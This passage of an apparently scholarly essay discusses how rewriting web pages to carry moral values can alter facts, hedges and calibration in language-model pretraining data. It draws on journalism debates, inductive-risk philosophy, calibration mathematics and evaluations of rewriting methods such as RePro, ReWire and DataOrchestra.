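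The dispute affects what a developer can reasonably ask of a rewriter. Suppose a page describes the treasurer of Marrenfeld only as cruel to the families, and the developer asks the rewriter to keep the facts and make the tone neutral. If the separatists are right, an exact neutral equivalent exists, and any lost fact is the rewriter's mistake. If Williams and Putnam are right, the rewriter can't follow the instruction exactly. "He was strict with them" leaves out the suffering, while "he caused them pain and gave it no thought" could also describe a dentist absorbed in his work. The rewriter's best option would be to report what the treasurer did, but the page doesn't include that information.

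Most value-carrying rewrites add thick words to a plain text. Both camps accept that thick words describe, so both warn that adding them can add factual claims. Changing "expelled" to "persecuted" adds a claim about the council's motives, and changing "employed" to "exploited" adds one about the terms of work. A separate sentence with a thin verdict, such as "This was wrong", doesn't change the facts. A developer who wants to add values without adding facts should therefore prefer thin words.

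### The argument over objectivity in American newsrooms

Journalists choose such words every day, and in recent years American journalists have argued over whether they should try to sound neutral. In *A Reckoning Over Objectivity, Led by Black Journalists* (2020), the reporter Wesley Lowery argued that white reporters and editors had largely decided what newspapers called objective truth. He called for "moral clarity" and wanted journalists to stop promising never to reveal a bias, and instead promise to be accurate and to question people they agree with as hard as anyone else.

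Lowery returned to the subject in *A Test of the News* (2023), where he complained that news organisations still use phrases such as "racially charged" and "officer-involved shooting". The second phrase omits who fired, so it leaves out a fact as well as a judgement. Some critics had thought he was attacking fact-based reporting, which he denied. He took his title from a 1920 study by Walter Lippmann and Charles Merz of The New York Times's coverage of the Russian Revolution. The paper had reported at least 91 times that the Bolshevik regime was close to collapse. Lippmann and Merz concluded that its journalists had seen "not what was, but what men wished to see".

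In *Beyond Objectivity* (2023), Leonard Downie and Andrew Heyward conclude from more than 75 interviews with news leaders, journalists and other experts that objectivity is no longer a relevant standard. They cite early coverage of climate change, which reporters often "balanced" with the views of people who denied climate change. They recommend that newsrooms discuss the values that influence which stories they choose and how they frame them, and consider publishing those values. But they are wary of journalists who claim moral clarity on controversial issues.

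In *Journalism's Essential Value* (2023), A. G. Sulzberger, the publisher of The New York Times, defended what he prefers to call independence, which means following the facts wherever they lead, even if they help the wrong side. In one of his examples, four young Rohingya sisters in a refugee camp told a Times reporter that soldiers had burned their home, killed their mother and abducted their father. Myanmar's army had done such things to many families, but after several more days the reporter found that little of the sisters' story was true. Aid groups had more sympathy for orphans than for intact families. In another example, trucks carrying aid caught fire at the Venezuelan border, and several world leaders blamed President Maduro's government, but video suggested that a protester's stray petrol bomb had most likely started the fire.

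In both cases the broader accusation was well founded but the particular story was false. A reporter who treated the accusation as evidence for the story would have misinformed readers, and a rewriter adding a vivid example of persecution could easily make the same mistake. Sulzberger's examples don't count against Lowery, though, because Lowery also asks reporters to check a story before they publish it.

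The two men differ more over wording. Sulzberger says the Times generally calls a Palestinian who carries out an attack in Israel a "militant", and that some readers complain that it should say "terrorist" and others "freedom fighter". "Militant" avoids taking a side but is less informative, because it doesn't distinguish someone who attacks soldiers from someone who attacks families on a bus. The label matters less if the story describes the attack. Poynter (2023) reviewed these essays and asked whether there was really a debate. The writers at least disagree about when to treat a moral question as settled. Sulzberger regards it as settled that racism is wrong, but wants reporters to treat questions such as the use of race in college admissions as open.

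### What experiments have found

Moral wording endangers the facts mainly if it affects more than readers' moral opinions. Durham, Rosen and Gronlund (2024), in *Blame framing and prior knowledge influence moral judgments*, tested how changing one word affected judgments of the 1921 attack by white residents of Tulsa, Oklahoma, on the city's Black community. They gave 306 people in Oklahoma and the United Kingdom an 827-word factual summary that was identical except that it referred to the attack nine times as a "riot", a "massacre" or an "event". Participants then answered nine questions about each group on a seven-point scale. Some questions concerned blame and punishment, and others were closer to fact, such as whether the group had known what would happen.

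The effects were small and not all in the expected direction. "Riot" led to the harshest average ratings of Black Tulsans among people who already knew about Tulsa, while "massacre" did so among people who didn't. The label made no significant difference to ratings of white Tulsans in either group. Prior knowledge had a larger effect, with people who lacked it rating Black Tulsans' causal responsibility nearly a point higher. Since the results for labels average all nine questions, they can't show whether the word changed anyone's factual beliefs. A 2026 study, *Victim framing shapes attitudes across diverse contexts*, found that calling someone a victim changed many people's moral evaluations in five scenarios, but these evaluations were also judgements about who was in the right.

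In *What Dilemma?* (2013), Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto argued that people adjust their beliefs about an act's consequences to fit their view of whether the act is right in itself. In one of their three studies, described in Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'*, 1,567 visitors to a website answered questions about issues such as capital punishment and the forceful interrogation of suspected terrorists. The more immoral people thought an act was, the less good and the more harm they expected it to do. This correlation could equally have arisen because beliefs about harm shaped the moral views. But in another study, people read an essay on whether capital punishment is inherently right or wrong, and it changed their beliefs about the benefits and harms of capital punishment even though it didn't mention consequences.

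Even asking people about their values can affect how they answer factual questions. In *Motivated political reasoning*, Barron, Becker and Huck (2025) ran a preregistered experiment with 1,863 Americans. One group of 375 answered factual questions on six topics, including migration, abortion and animal welfare. Another group of 385 first said whether they agreed with moral statements on the same topics. Overall, the two groups gave almost identical factual answers. Among people on both the left and the right, however, those who had considered their values first were closer to the average belief in their own camp.

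People also judge evidence more harshly when its conclusion offends them. Colombo and colleagues showed 101 people six short reports of invented studies, half of them with morally offensive conclusions, such as that men succeed more because they have greater mental capacities. On a five-point scale, participants rated the offensive reports lower than the neutral ones for plausibility (3.25 against 3.62) and for how well the study was conducted (3.36 against 3.76). One neutral finding, that breakfast helps people keep a healthy weight, was much more believable to begin with, but Colombo and colleagues report that the bias remained when they controlled for prior credibility. Paying people to be accurate didn't remove the bias.

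These participants brought their own moral and political commitments to the task, so the results don't predict what a language model would learn from similar text. They do suggest that many web pages contain facts that their authors distorted to support a value, even before any rewriting.

### How much evidence is enough

Scientists must also decide when the evidence is strong enough to assert something. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this decision brings values into the scientific method itself. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist must judge whether it is probable enough to accept, and the probability required depends on how bad a mistake would be. Accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison should require much stronger evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call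 the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

Suppose regulators are deciding whether to restrict a solvent that may damage the kidneys. Restricting a harmless solvent (a false alarm) causes a loss of 1 unit, and failing to restrict a harmful one (a miss) causes a loss of 9. If p is the probability that the solvent is harmful, restricting it has an expected loss of 1 − p, and leaving it alone has an expected loss of 9p. Restriction has the lower expected loss when 9p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is above 0.1. In general, the threshold is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the two losses.

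If p is 0.15 based on the studies, restriction has an expected loss of 0.85 and inaction has an expected loss of 1.35, so the regulators should restrict the solvent even though it is probably harmless. If the loss from a miss were only 1, the threshold would be 0.5 and they should not restrict it. The probability is 0.15 in both cases because it depends on the kidney studies, not on the losses.

A rewriter told to promote caution might well turn this into "Regulators restricted the solvent because it damages the kidneys." That sentence presents the decision as if it were evidence of harm. It also leaves out the probability, which a reader with different losses would need. For a hospital with no good substitute, a false alarm might carry a loss of 4, which raises its threshold to 4/13, or about 0.31. At a 0.15 probability of harm, the hospital should keep using the solvent, but it couldn't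 work that out from the rewritten page. If a model learned from such pages that a hundred solvents of this kind were harmful, it would be wrong about roughly 85 of them.

Rudner anticipated the objection that scientists should just report the probability and leave the decision to others. He answered that a scientist who settles on a probability p has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p. Richard Jeffrey rejected this in 1956, arguing that scientists could hold and report a degree of belief without accepting anything further. He added that they couldn't choose one correct threshold for accepting a hypothesis, because a doctor deciding whether to vaccinate a child and a vet deciding whether to vaccinate a monkey may rely on the same finding. Isaac Levi distinguished believing a hypothesis from acting on it, and argued that the practical consequences of a mistake matter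 only to the action.

Heather Douglas, who revived Rudner's argument, pointed to choices that scientists make before they have any probability to report. In her best-known example, pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin and disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Someone had to classify the borderline slides before calculating a cancer rate, and counting them as cancer makes false alarms more likely. The 0.15 for the solvent might rest on similar choices. Gregor Betz (2013) replied that scientists can disclose such choices and hedge their conclusions, for instance by giving a range, until they assert only what is beyond reasonable doubt. His defence depends on the hedges reaching the reader, so it fails if a rewriter removes them.

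According to Dressel, many specialists now reject value-free science as either impossible or a bad ideal. Hoyningen-Huene (2023) explains in *Objectivity, value-free science, and inductive risk* that the ideal keeps non-scientific values out of the assessment of evidence but still lets them influence which topics scientists study.

### When a value takes the place of evidence

In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas rejects the ideal but sets a limit on values that its defenders could accept. She allows scientists to use values to decide how much evidence is enough, but not as a reason to think that a claim is true. Arguing that believing the claim would do good doesn't help either. The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out that we can't work out whether it would be beneficial to believe a drug is safe unless we already know how likely it is to be safe.

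The same line applies to history and journalism, and a reader can check whether a text crosses it by imagining a writer with the same evidence and different values. That writer might choose another topic, prefer "event" to "massacre", or recommend restricting the solvent only if the probability of harm is above 0.5. Such choices can mislead, as Zhu Xi's omissions did, and a thick word needs facts to support it. But both writers should put the probability that the solvent is harmful at 0.15, and both should report that the Rohingya sisters' mother is alive. If a factual claim changes when only the values have changed, the writer used a value in place of evidence. Zhu Xi's commentators did this when they explained the fall of the Qin by its lack of benevolence, and the Times did it when it kept announcing the end of the Bolsheviks.

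## Calibration: what theory predicts and what has been measured

When a rewriter uses a value instead of evidence to decide what to assert, it changes how often the corpus makes a particular claim. A language model's confidence comes from those frequencies, so rewriting can change its calibration as well as its answers.

### Why a model ends up calibrated to the rewritten text

Suppose a share f of the documents about an event say that its cause was A, and the rest say it was B. A model that gives A the probability q pays a penalty of −ln q on the documents that say A and −ln(1 − q) on those that say B. Its average penalty is

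L(q) = −f ln q − (1 − f) ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −f/q + (1 − f)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q equals f. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives A a probability equal to A's share of the text, whatever caused the event. If a developer trains on rewrites, f is the share of the rewrites that give A as the cause.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. If a model is 70 percent confident on some set of questions but gets only 60 percent right, it could lower its loss by shifting probability away from its top answer whenever its confidence is 70 percent. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind would help. They assume, with some support from experiments, that pretraining finds the corrections that are easy to learn.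 *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) adds the caveat that a model too limited to represent the correction can reach its lowest possible loss and still be miscalibrated.

### How to measure the gap

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares a model's confidence with an answer key. A tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 80 to 90 percent, and finds the difference between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin. The ECE is the average of these differences, ignoring their signs and weighting each bin by its number of answers:

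ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the set of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, acc is the share that are correct and conf is the average confidence. Suppose a model gives 200 answers at 90 percent confidence and gets 160 right, then gives 300 at 60 percent and gets 180 right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0, so the ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.04. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that the result depends on how the tester draws the bins. A model can also score near zero by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy.

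Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two sets of probabilities and needs no answer key. It is the extra loss a model pays for using probabilities Q when the text actually follows probabilities P:

D(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

For each outcome x, we multiply how often x occurs by the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under P and Q, then add up the results. The total is zero only if P and Q match. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

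Calibration can be measured against human opinion as well as fact. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity* (Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2024) used related measures to compare models' probabilities with how human voters split over moral dilemmas, and found that fine-tuning brought the models closer to the votes. The same method could show whether training on text rewritten to carry values makes a model treat contested moral questions as settled.

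### A disputed cause, worked through

Of 100 documents on a disputed cause, 60 say A and 40 say B. A rewriter whose lesson works better with A turns a quarter of the B documents into A documents. The corpus now has 70 that say A and 30 that say B, so the model learns 70/30. Its excess loss against the original corpus is

0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ −0.0925 + 0.1151 ≈ 0.0226 nats

If the developer rewrites only half of the documents, taken evenly from both sides, five documents change and the model learns a 65/35 split. The excess loss is about 0.0054 nats. Halving the shift cuts the excess loss by about three quarters because, for small shifts, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift.

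Even the larger figure would be easy to overlook, because the added loss occurs only where a document names the cause and averages less than 0.00005 nats per token over a 500-token document. A developer who monitored only the average loss on original text would almost certainly miss a ten-point change in the model's answer.

Whether that change makes the model less accurate depends on how accurate the original corpus was. Suppose a thousand disputes have the same 60/40 split, and newly opened archives show that the majority view was right in 800 of them. The model trained on the original text gives the majority view a probability of 60 percent, 20 points too low, while the model trained on the rewritten text gives it 70 percent, 10 points too low.

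| Training text | Probability the model gives A | Excess loss against the original corpus (nats) | Excess loss against the truth, if A is right 80 percent of the time (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 60 percent | 0 | 0.0915 |
| Half rewritten | 65 percent | 0.0054 | 0.0542 |
| All rewritten | 70 percent | 0.0226 | 0.0257 |

In this case rewriting improves calibration to the truth, as it might when a well-informed rewriter corrects a popular misconception. If the majority view was right in only 600 of the disputes, the original model was perfectly calibrated and rewriting makes it 10 points overconfident. A rewriter with better evidence than the web pages has some chance of moving the text toward the truth, but one that favours A because it makes a better lesson could do so only by luck.

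### Whether models really match the frequencies

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions all followed the same false rule, the models split their probability almost evenly between the two. The correct solution got 43.5 to 48.8 percent in models with up to 86 million parameters, and 49.3 to 50.7 percent in models with 418 million to 3.08 billion. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall in the smaller models to a difference in solution length. When false solutions outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, the false solution got the higher probability in 72 percent of pairs. At 80 to 20, this rose to 90 percent.

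Random errors had less influence. With equal numbers of correct and randomly wrong solutions, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct one 59.0 percent. This suggests a model may partly discount a rewriter's random errors, but not changes that always favour the same moral. The analogy is loose because these were small models trained mainly on mathematics. In one variant, a consistent false rule also lost some of its influence, for reasons Krestnikov couldn't identify.

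Fine-tuning on conflicting facts also splits a model's probability between them. In *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), GPT-2 XL gave two conflicting answers average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41 after fine-tuning on both, compared with 0.66 for an answer with no conflicting alternative.

A user may not be able to correct a distorted frequency by putting better evidence in the question. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested a similar situation with descriptions that fitted two similar scientists until a final fact ruled one of them out. Across 2,925 questions, error rates for different GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek configurations ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 percent. Models made many of these errors even though they answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts in isolation. Hu and colleagues blame strong associations from pretraining,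 such as the one between Einstein and relativity, but they didn't vary the pretraining text, so they can't confirm that frequency was the cause.

### Why a lost "probably" is a separate problem

Rewriting can damage the way a model expresses confidence without changing the 60/40 split. Suppose all 100 documents contain the word "probably", and the rewriter deletes it but never changes the cause. The trained model still gives A 60 percent, so the divergence over causes is zero. But when it writes about the event, it states without qualification that the cause was A about six times in ten, and B the other four. Someone who asks once gets one confident answer and can't tell from it that the model gives A only 60 percent.

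Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish a model's internal probabilities from the confidence it states when asked ("I am 80% sure") and from behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. A model can be well calibrated on one of these and badly calibrated on another, and most users see only the text. The grading scheme in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), which compares a model's output with a source document, has a separate error code for changes of certainty, such as replacing "confirmed" with "claims", even when the claim itself is still there.

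Removing hedges loses more information about uncertainty when a fact has only one source. If 100 documents cover a fact, disagreement between them preserves some of the uncertainty even after the hedges are removed. If the Marrenfeld page is the only one that mentions the treasurer's advice, the word "probably" is the only sign that the claim is uncertain.

### Why rescaling can't fix an error confined to some topics

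Developers can often correct general overconfidence after training by fitting a function that converts the model's confidence into a more accurate figure. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) applied several such functions to the confidence that GPT-5-mini stated on a dataset about humour. The ECE was 0.329 without correction, 0.136 with temperature scaling, which fits one parameter, and 0.031 with Platt scaling, which fits two.

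Although Platt scaling made the model's confidence match its accuracy on average, the adjusted confidence did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, was still 0.235 after scaling, while constant 50 percent confidence would score 0.25.

These functions take only the confidence as input, so they adjust every answer given at 70 percent in the same way. Suppose a model gives 500 chemistry answers and 500 history answers at 70 percent confidence, and the rewriter distorted only the history pages. The model gets 350 chemistry answers right, which matches its confidence, but only 300 history answers. Its overall accuracy is 65 percent, so the best correction changes every 70 to 65. The overall ECE drops from 0.05 to zero, but the model is now 5 points underconfident about chemistry and still 5 points overconfident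 about history. The average error within the topics is 5 points before and after the correction.

A repair would have to treat history separately, using history questions with reliable answers, which are hard to find for disputed events. Multicalibration means calibration within many groups at once, and *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) connects it with ordinary training. That connection doesn't help here, because a large network trained on distorted history would be well calibrated to the distorted version.

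### What post-training does to calibration

The most cited measurement comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. Its charts, reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), show that the pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and that reinforcement learning weakened the match. GPT-4 was still much better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on medical exam questions in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023). Answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability.

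Nakkiran and colleagues found the same general pattern in more than 650 tests of Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped answers with the same meaning and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Nearly all models with only pretraining were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence, including models with a billion parameters or fewer. Post-trained versions were often miscalibrated, and usually overconfident.

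Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B and found that calibration depended on the type of post-training. It stayed fairly good after supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same loss as pretraining, but was much worse in the version that had also been through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model towards answers people prefer. Step-by-step reasoning also disrupted calibration on mathematics and made the pretrained models underconfident.

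Good calibration on short answers may not extend to long ones. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) studied models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* and found that small errors accumulate as a model writes, at about the same rate in large models as in small ones. A pretrained model that is well calibrated on trivia could therefore still drift when writing several pages of history.

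It is hard to tell how current commercial models compare. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public documentation for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases elsewhere.

None of these studies compared models pretrained on rewritten and original text. They do suggest one way rewriting could cause overconfidence, because the rewriter is usually a post-trained model. If it writes more confidently than the evidence allows, the new model will learn that confidence in pretraining. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense raise this concern about synthetic data in general, but they didn't test it experimentally.

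### Experiments with synthetic text

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, compared the effects of fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on equal-sized samples from OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote, and Alpaca, which an OpenAI model generated. Alpaca damaged calibration more. They suspect this was because its examples resembled one another, but they call this explanation mostly intuition, and the two datasets differed in other ways. If they are right, a corpus in which one rewriter gives thousands of pages the same lesson would carry a similar risk. In contrast to the GPT-4 report's findings, reinforcement learning did little further harm, but they applied it to a model that instruction tuning had already made less calibrated.

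Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, report that ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.14 when a model's own unfiltered output made up 30 percent of its fine-tuning data. They say that calibration worsened before accuracy did, and recommend ECE as an early warning. This is weak evidence because two tables give different accuracies for the same conditions, 23.8 and 19.3 percent. If the lower figure is correct, accuracy had already fallen substantially from its starting point of 24.1 percent.

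Synthetic data can also help. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning 12 models on synthetic mathematical distributions made their random choices follow requested probabilities more closely, and the improvement carried over to natural language. Choosing at random with the right frequencies is a different skill from knowing how likely an answer is to be correct, but the result counts against the idea that synthetic text inherently harms calibration.

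All three experiments changed the fine-tuning data. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* is more relevant here because it mixed rephrased web pages into pretraining. The average benchmark score was 13.8 without synthetic text, higher at every proportion from 10 to 90 percent, and 16.8 at the best mixtures. These scores depend on how many answers are correct, so a model could score higher while becoming more overconfident about the answers it gets wrong.

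### Calibration and hallucination

A perfectly calibrated model can still state falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala showed this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and Kalai and colleagues later extended the result. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text gives an estimate of how much the model has not seen. Leaving out some small terms, the result is

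hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration

If 20 percent of birthday facts appear only once in the pretraining data, a well-calibrated pretrained model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for that answer, which rewards guessing.

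Rewriting a page in four styles makes each of its facts appear several times, which affects the share of facts seen only once. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the effect of repetition by fine-tuning small models on invented biographies. When they repeated 5 percent of the examples ten times near the end of training, T5-Small hallucinated about 40 percent less but became less well calibrated. In GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8 to 10 percent. Rewrites might involve a similar trade-off, but the examples in this study were all true and were repeated word for word.

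The theorem also assumes that the training text is true. If a rewriter adds deaths to the Marrenfeld page and the model later repeats them, the model is reproducing its training text accurately. Kalai and colleagues treat such copied errors separately, under the heading "garbage in, garbage out". Better calibration to the corpus would only make the model reproduce these errors more faithfully, so a developer has to look for them by comparing each rewrite with its source.

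## What rewriting does to facts, certainty and standpoint

Developers often rewrite web pages just to get cleaner text, or more of it. Researchers can compare these rewrites with their sources to see how much rewriting alone changes a page. That gives a baseline for rewrites meant to carry values, since some of the damage in them would have happened anyway.

### How RePro trains a rewriter to stay faithful

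The methods in *Rephrasing the Web* and *Recycling the Web*, known as WRAP and ReWire, prompt a ready-made language model to rewrite each page. *RePro*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, describes a method of the same name that trains a small model of 1 or 4 billion parameters to do the rewriting. The model receives a web page and instructions to paraphrase it, delete adverts and menus, and add no new claims. It writes eight versions of the page, and the training procedure scores each one.

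The score has four parts. For quality, a separate model called DataMan grades both the page and the rewrite from 1 to 5, and the reward is the difference between the two grades. The other three parts reward faithfulness, and each is worth 1 point or nothing. A rewrite earns the point for meaning if its BERTScore, a measure of similarity to the source, is at least 0.65. It earns the point for structure if a language model judges that the format is unchanged, so that a list is still a list. It earns the point for length if it is no more than 25 percent longer than the page. The total is

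r = 3 × (Q′ − Q) + M + S + L

where Q′ and Q are DataMan's grades for the rewrite and the page, and M, S and L are the points for meaning, structure and length. Training makes the model more likely to produce versions that beat the average of their group of eight, and less likely to produce those that fall below it.

None of these rewards checks facts against the source. DataMan's grade covers accuracy, but it is based on one text at a time, so it can't show whether the rewriter changed anything. A rise of one grade is worth 3 points, as much as all three faithfulness rewards together. Suppose a rewriter tidies the page about Marrenfeld, raises its grade from 3 to 4, and passes the three faithfulness tests, for a score of 6. If it also invents a sentence about families dying in the snow, and the livelier page gets a 5 and still passes the tests, it scores 9.

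The faithfulness rewards still matter a great deal. When the researchers removed them, the quality reward rose quickly and the other three fell sharply.

### What the key-point test counts

*RePro* tested how well its trained rewriter kept to its sources on 30,000 pages, by checking whether each rewrite supported, omitted or contradicted the source's key points, which are individual checkable claims. The rewrites supported 95 percent of key points and omitted up to 92 percent fewer than rewrites from the prompted rewriters, WRAP and ReWire.

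Those two figures give a rough idea of how much a prompted rewriter can lose. RePro omitted or contradicted the remaining 5 percent of key points. If nearly all of those were omissions, a 92 percent reduction means the worse of the two prompted rewriters dropped around 60 percent of the key points. If more of them were contradictions, it dropped fewer.

An example in the paper's appendix shows what the test leaves out. The source is a short web page with five facts about Gallipoli, the Turkish peninsula that British and colonial forces attacked in 1915. One is a list of deaths by nationality, from 43,000 British down to 1,370 Indian.

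| Rewriter | What happened to the deaths | Something the page doesn't say |
|---|---|---|
| RePro | Kept the numbers but called them "casualties" | The Allies made "initial advances" |
| RePro without its faithfulness rewards | Kept the numbers but called them estimates | The operation began on 19 May 1915 |
| RePro with a different quality score | Left out every number | There was heavy loss of life on both sides |
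| WRAP | Kept | The campaign is a symbol of bravery and sacrifice |
| ReWire | Kept | The assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand led to the war |

ReWire's version is six paragraphs long and also covers Winston Churchill's resignation and several battles. Most of the additions are true, but the rewrite names Mustafa Kemal as the leader of the Ottoman forces, when he commanded one division of an army under the German general Otto Liman von Sanders. The date of 19 May is also wrong, because the landings began on 25 April, which the same rewrite correctly gives as the date of ANZAC Day.

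Yet ReWire's version should do very well on the key-point test, because it keeps all five of the page's facts. The test checks each claim in the source against the rewrite, so it finds omissions and contradictions but not additions. To find additions, an auditor also has to check each claim in the rewrite against the source.

RePro's own version is the closest of the five, but it uses the word "casualties", which in a military context usually includes the wounded. A reader could therefore take 43,000 as the total for British killed and wounded, which would be far too low. A key-point test might well count this as support, since the number and the nationality both match.

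The page also doesn't mention bravery. The WRAP and ReWire rewrites both contained praise for the soldiers' bravery and sacrifice, as did the version without faithfulness rewards, although nobody had asked for a moral message. An audit of value-carrying rewrites therefore needs a comparison group of ordinary ones. Without it, auditors will attribute to the moral prompt some praise and condemnation that the rewriter would have added anyway.

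### Why similarity scores barely register a lost "probably"

Many developers check rewrites with a similarity score because it takes little compute. Commonly, a model turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Texts on the same subject in similar words score near 1.

Nguyen and colleagues measured how similar 1,000 pages were to their ReWire versions. The versions were usually more similar to their sources than two random pages are to each other, but less similar than Wikipedia-style paraphrases are to theirs. Nguyen and colleagues say the rewriter mostly paraphrased where similarity was above 0.8.

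Their own example of a high-similarity pair is less reassuring. The source is a clumsy web page about surgery without blood transfusions, which argues that the technique saves money. The rewrite keeps that argument and adds that the technique lowers the risk of complications from transfusion and improves patients' safety. Neither claim is in the source, though both may be medically reasonable. A low score, meanwhile, can be harmless. In one low-similarity pair, the source was computer-generated gibberish with no facts to distort. It contained phrases such as "insert excel into onenote", and the rewriter turned it into ordinary instructions for doing that.

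BERTScore, which RePro uses, compares texts word by word. It gives every token a list of numbers that depends on its context, then finds the most similar token in the other text. For a source with n tokens x₁ to xₙ and a rewrite with tokens yⱼ, the share of the source that the rewrite recovers is

R = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ sim(xᵢ, yⱼ)

A matching calculation from the rewrite's side gives P, and the final score is 2PR/(P + R).

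Suppose the Marrenfeld page has 200 tokens and a rewriter deletes only "probably". If the other 199 tokens still match perfectly and the closest match for "probably" has a similarity of 0.4, then R is 199.4/200, or 0.997, P is 1, and the score is about 0.9985. RePro's rewrites average 0.75, mostly because the rewriter paraphrased whole sentences. Deleting the hedge therefore lowers the score by only 0.0015, compared with about 0.25 for ordinary rewording. Any threshold strict enough to catch the deletion would also reject almost every accurate paraphrase. Changing 1764 to 1746 would probably lower the score even less, because the two years would be a closer match.

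This problem is worse for repetitive or badly written pages, whose rewrites may score low because the rewriter improved them. Meanwhile, the rewrite of a good page may score close to 1 even with one false date.

### Checking each rewrite, or rewriting less

A language model that reads both the original and the rewrite can look for particular errors. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one as a verifier in *DataOrchestra*. They wanted to train a small model, the orchestrator, to decide what each piece of a web page needs: deletion, no change, removal of junk lines, repair of the wording, or added explanation. To create its training examples, they had a rewriter carry out each plan. The verifier then checked whether the rewriter had removed the visible junk, invented any facts or lost any information. If a rewrite failed, the verifier wrote a corrective instruction and the rewriter tried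 again, up to five times. If it kept failing, Huang and colleagues removed the rewriting step from the plan.

The verifier is used only to create the training examples. When the finished orchestrator processes a corpus, it writes the instructions for each rewrite itself. Some of these instructions are to add relevant knowledge, so the method is meant to prevent only false additions.

Huang and colleagues then had a large language model compare 700,000 documents with their rewrites. DataOrchestra's rewrites lost the least information and contained the fewest factual errors, followed by RePro's and then ReWire's. The key-point test, which a different team ran, also ranked RePro above ReWire, so the two results support each other. DataOrchestra's lead is harder to interpret because the same model, Qwen3-235B, served as both the verifier and the judge in the comparison, and errors it tends to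 overlook could have passed both times. ReWire was also at a disadvantage because Huang and colleagues ran it with a 4-billion-parameter rewriter instead of the original 70-billion-parameter one.

Another way to protect the facts is to rewrite fewer pages. In *ReScraper*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to extract the main text from a web page and then keep, edit, delete or rewrite it. In the training examples, they used rewriting only for pages that another model had marked for deletion but that still had some educational value, and RePro supplied the rewritten text. Editing can only remove words, so most surviving pages keep their authors' wording. But an edit can delete a short string from the middle of a line, so it could remove "probably" or "not".

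The approach doesn't seem to make models less capable. Models pretrained on ReScraper's output scored 3.8 to 4.7 percent higher across 22 tests than models trained on the best alternative at each of three sizes (400 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters). At 1.4 billion parameters, the lead over DataOrchestra was 6.6 percent.

### Why unfaithful text can raise test scores

Rewriting usually makes models more knowledgeable, even if it damages facts. *RePro* reports that adding its rewrites to original text raised average scores on 22 tests by 3.7 to 14.5 percent. Nguyen and colleagues found that ReWire's additions raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on one version of TruthfulQA from 36.1 to 40.6 percent, and its accuracy on tests of world knowledge from 51.3 to 54.3 percent.

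Faithfulness seems to contribute to these gains. In *RePro*, a 400-million-parameter model scored 21.7 on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect, but only 19.5 when the rewriter was trained without the faithfulness rewards. WRAP's rewrites, which are less faithful, lowered the score of the largest model tested from 35.4 to 34.0.

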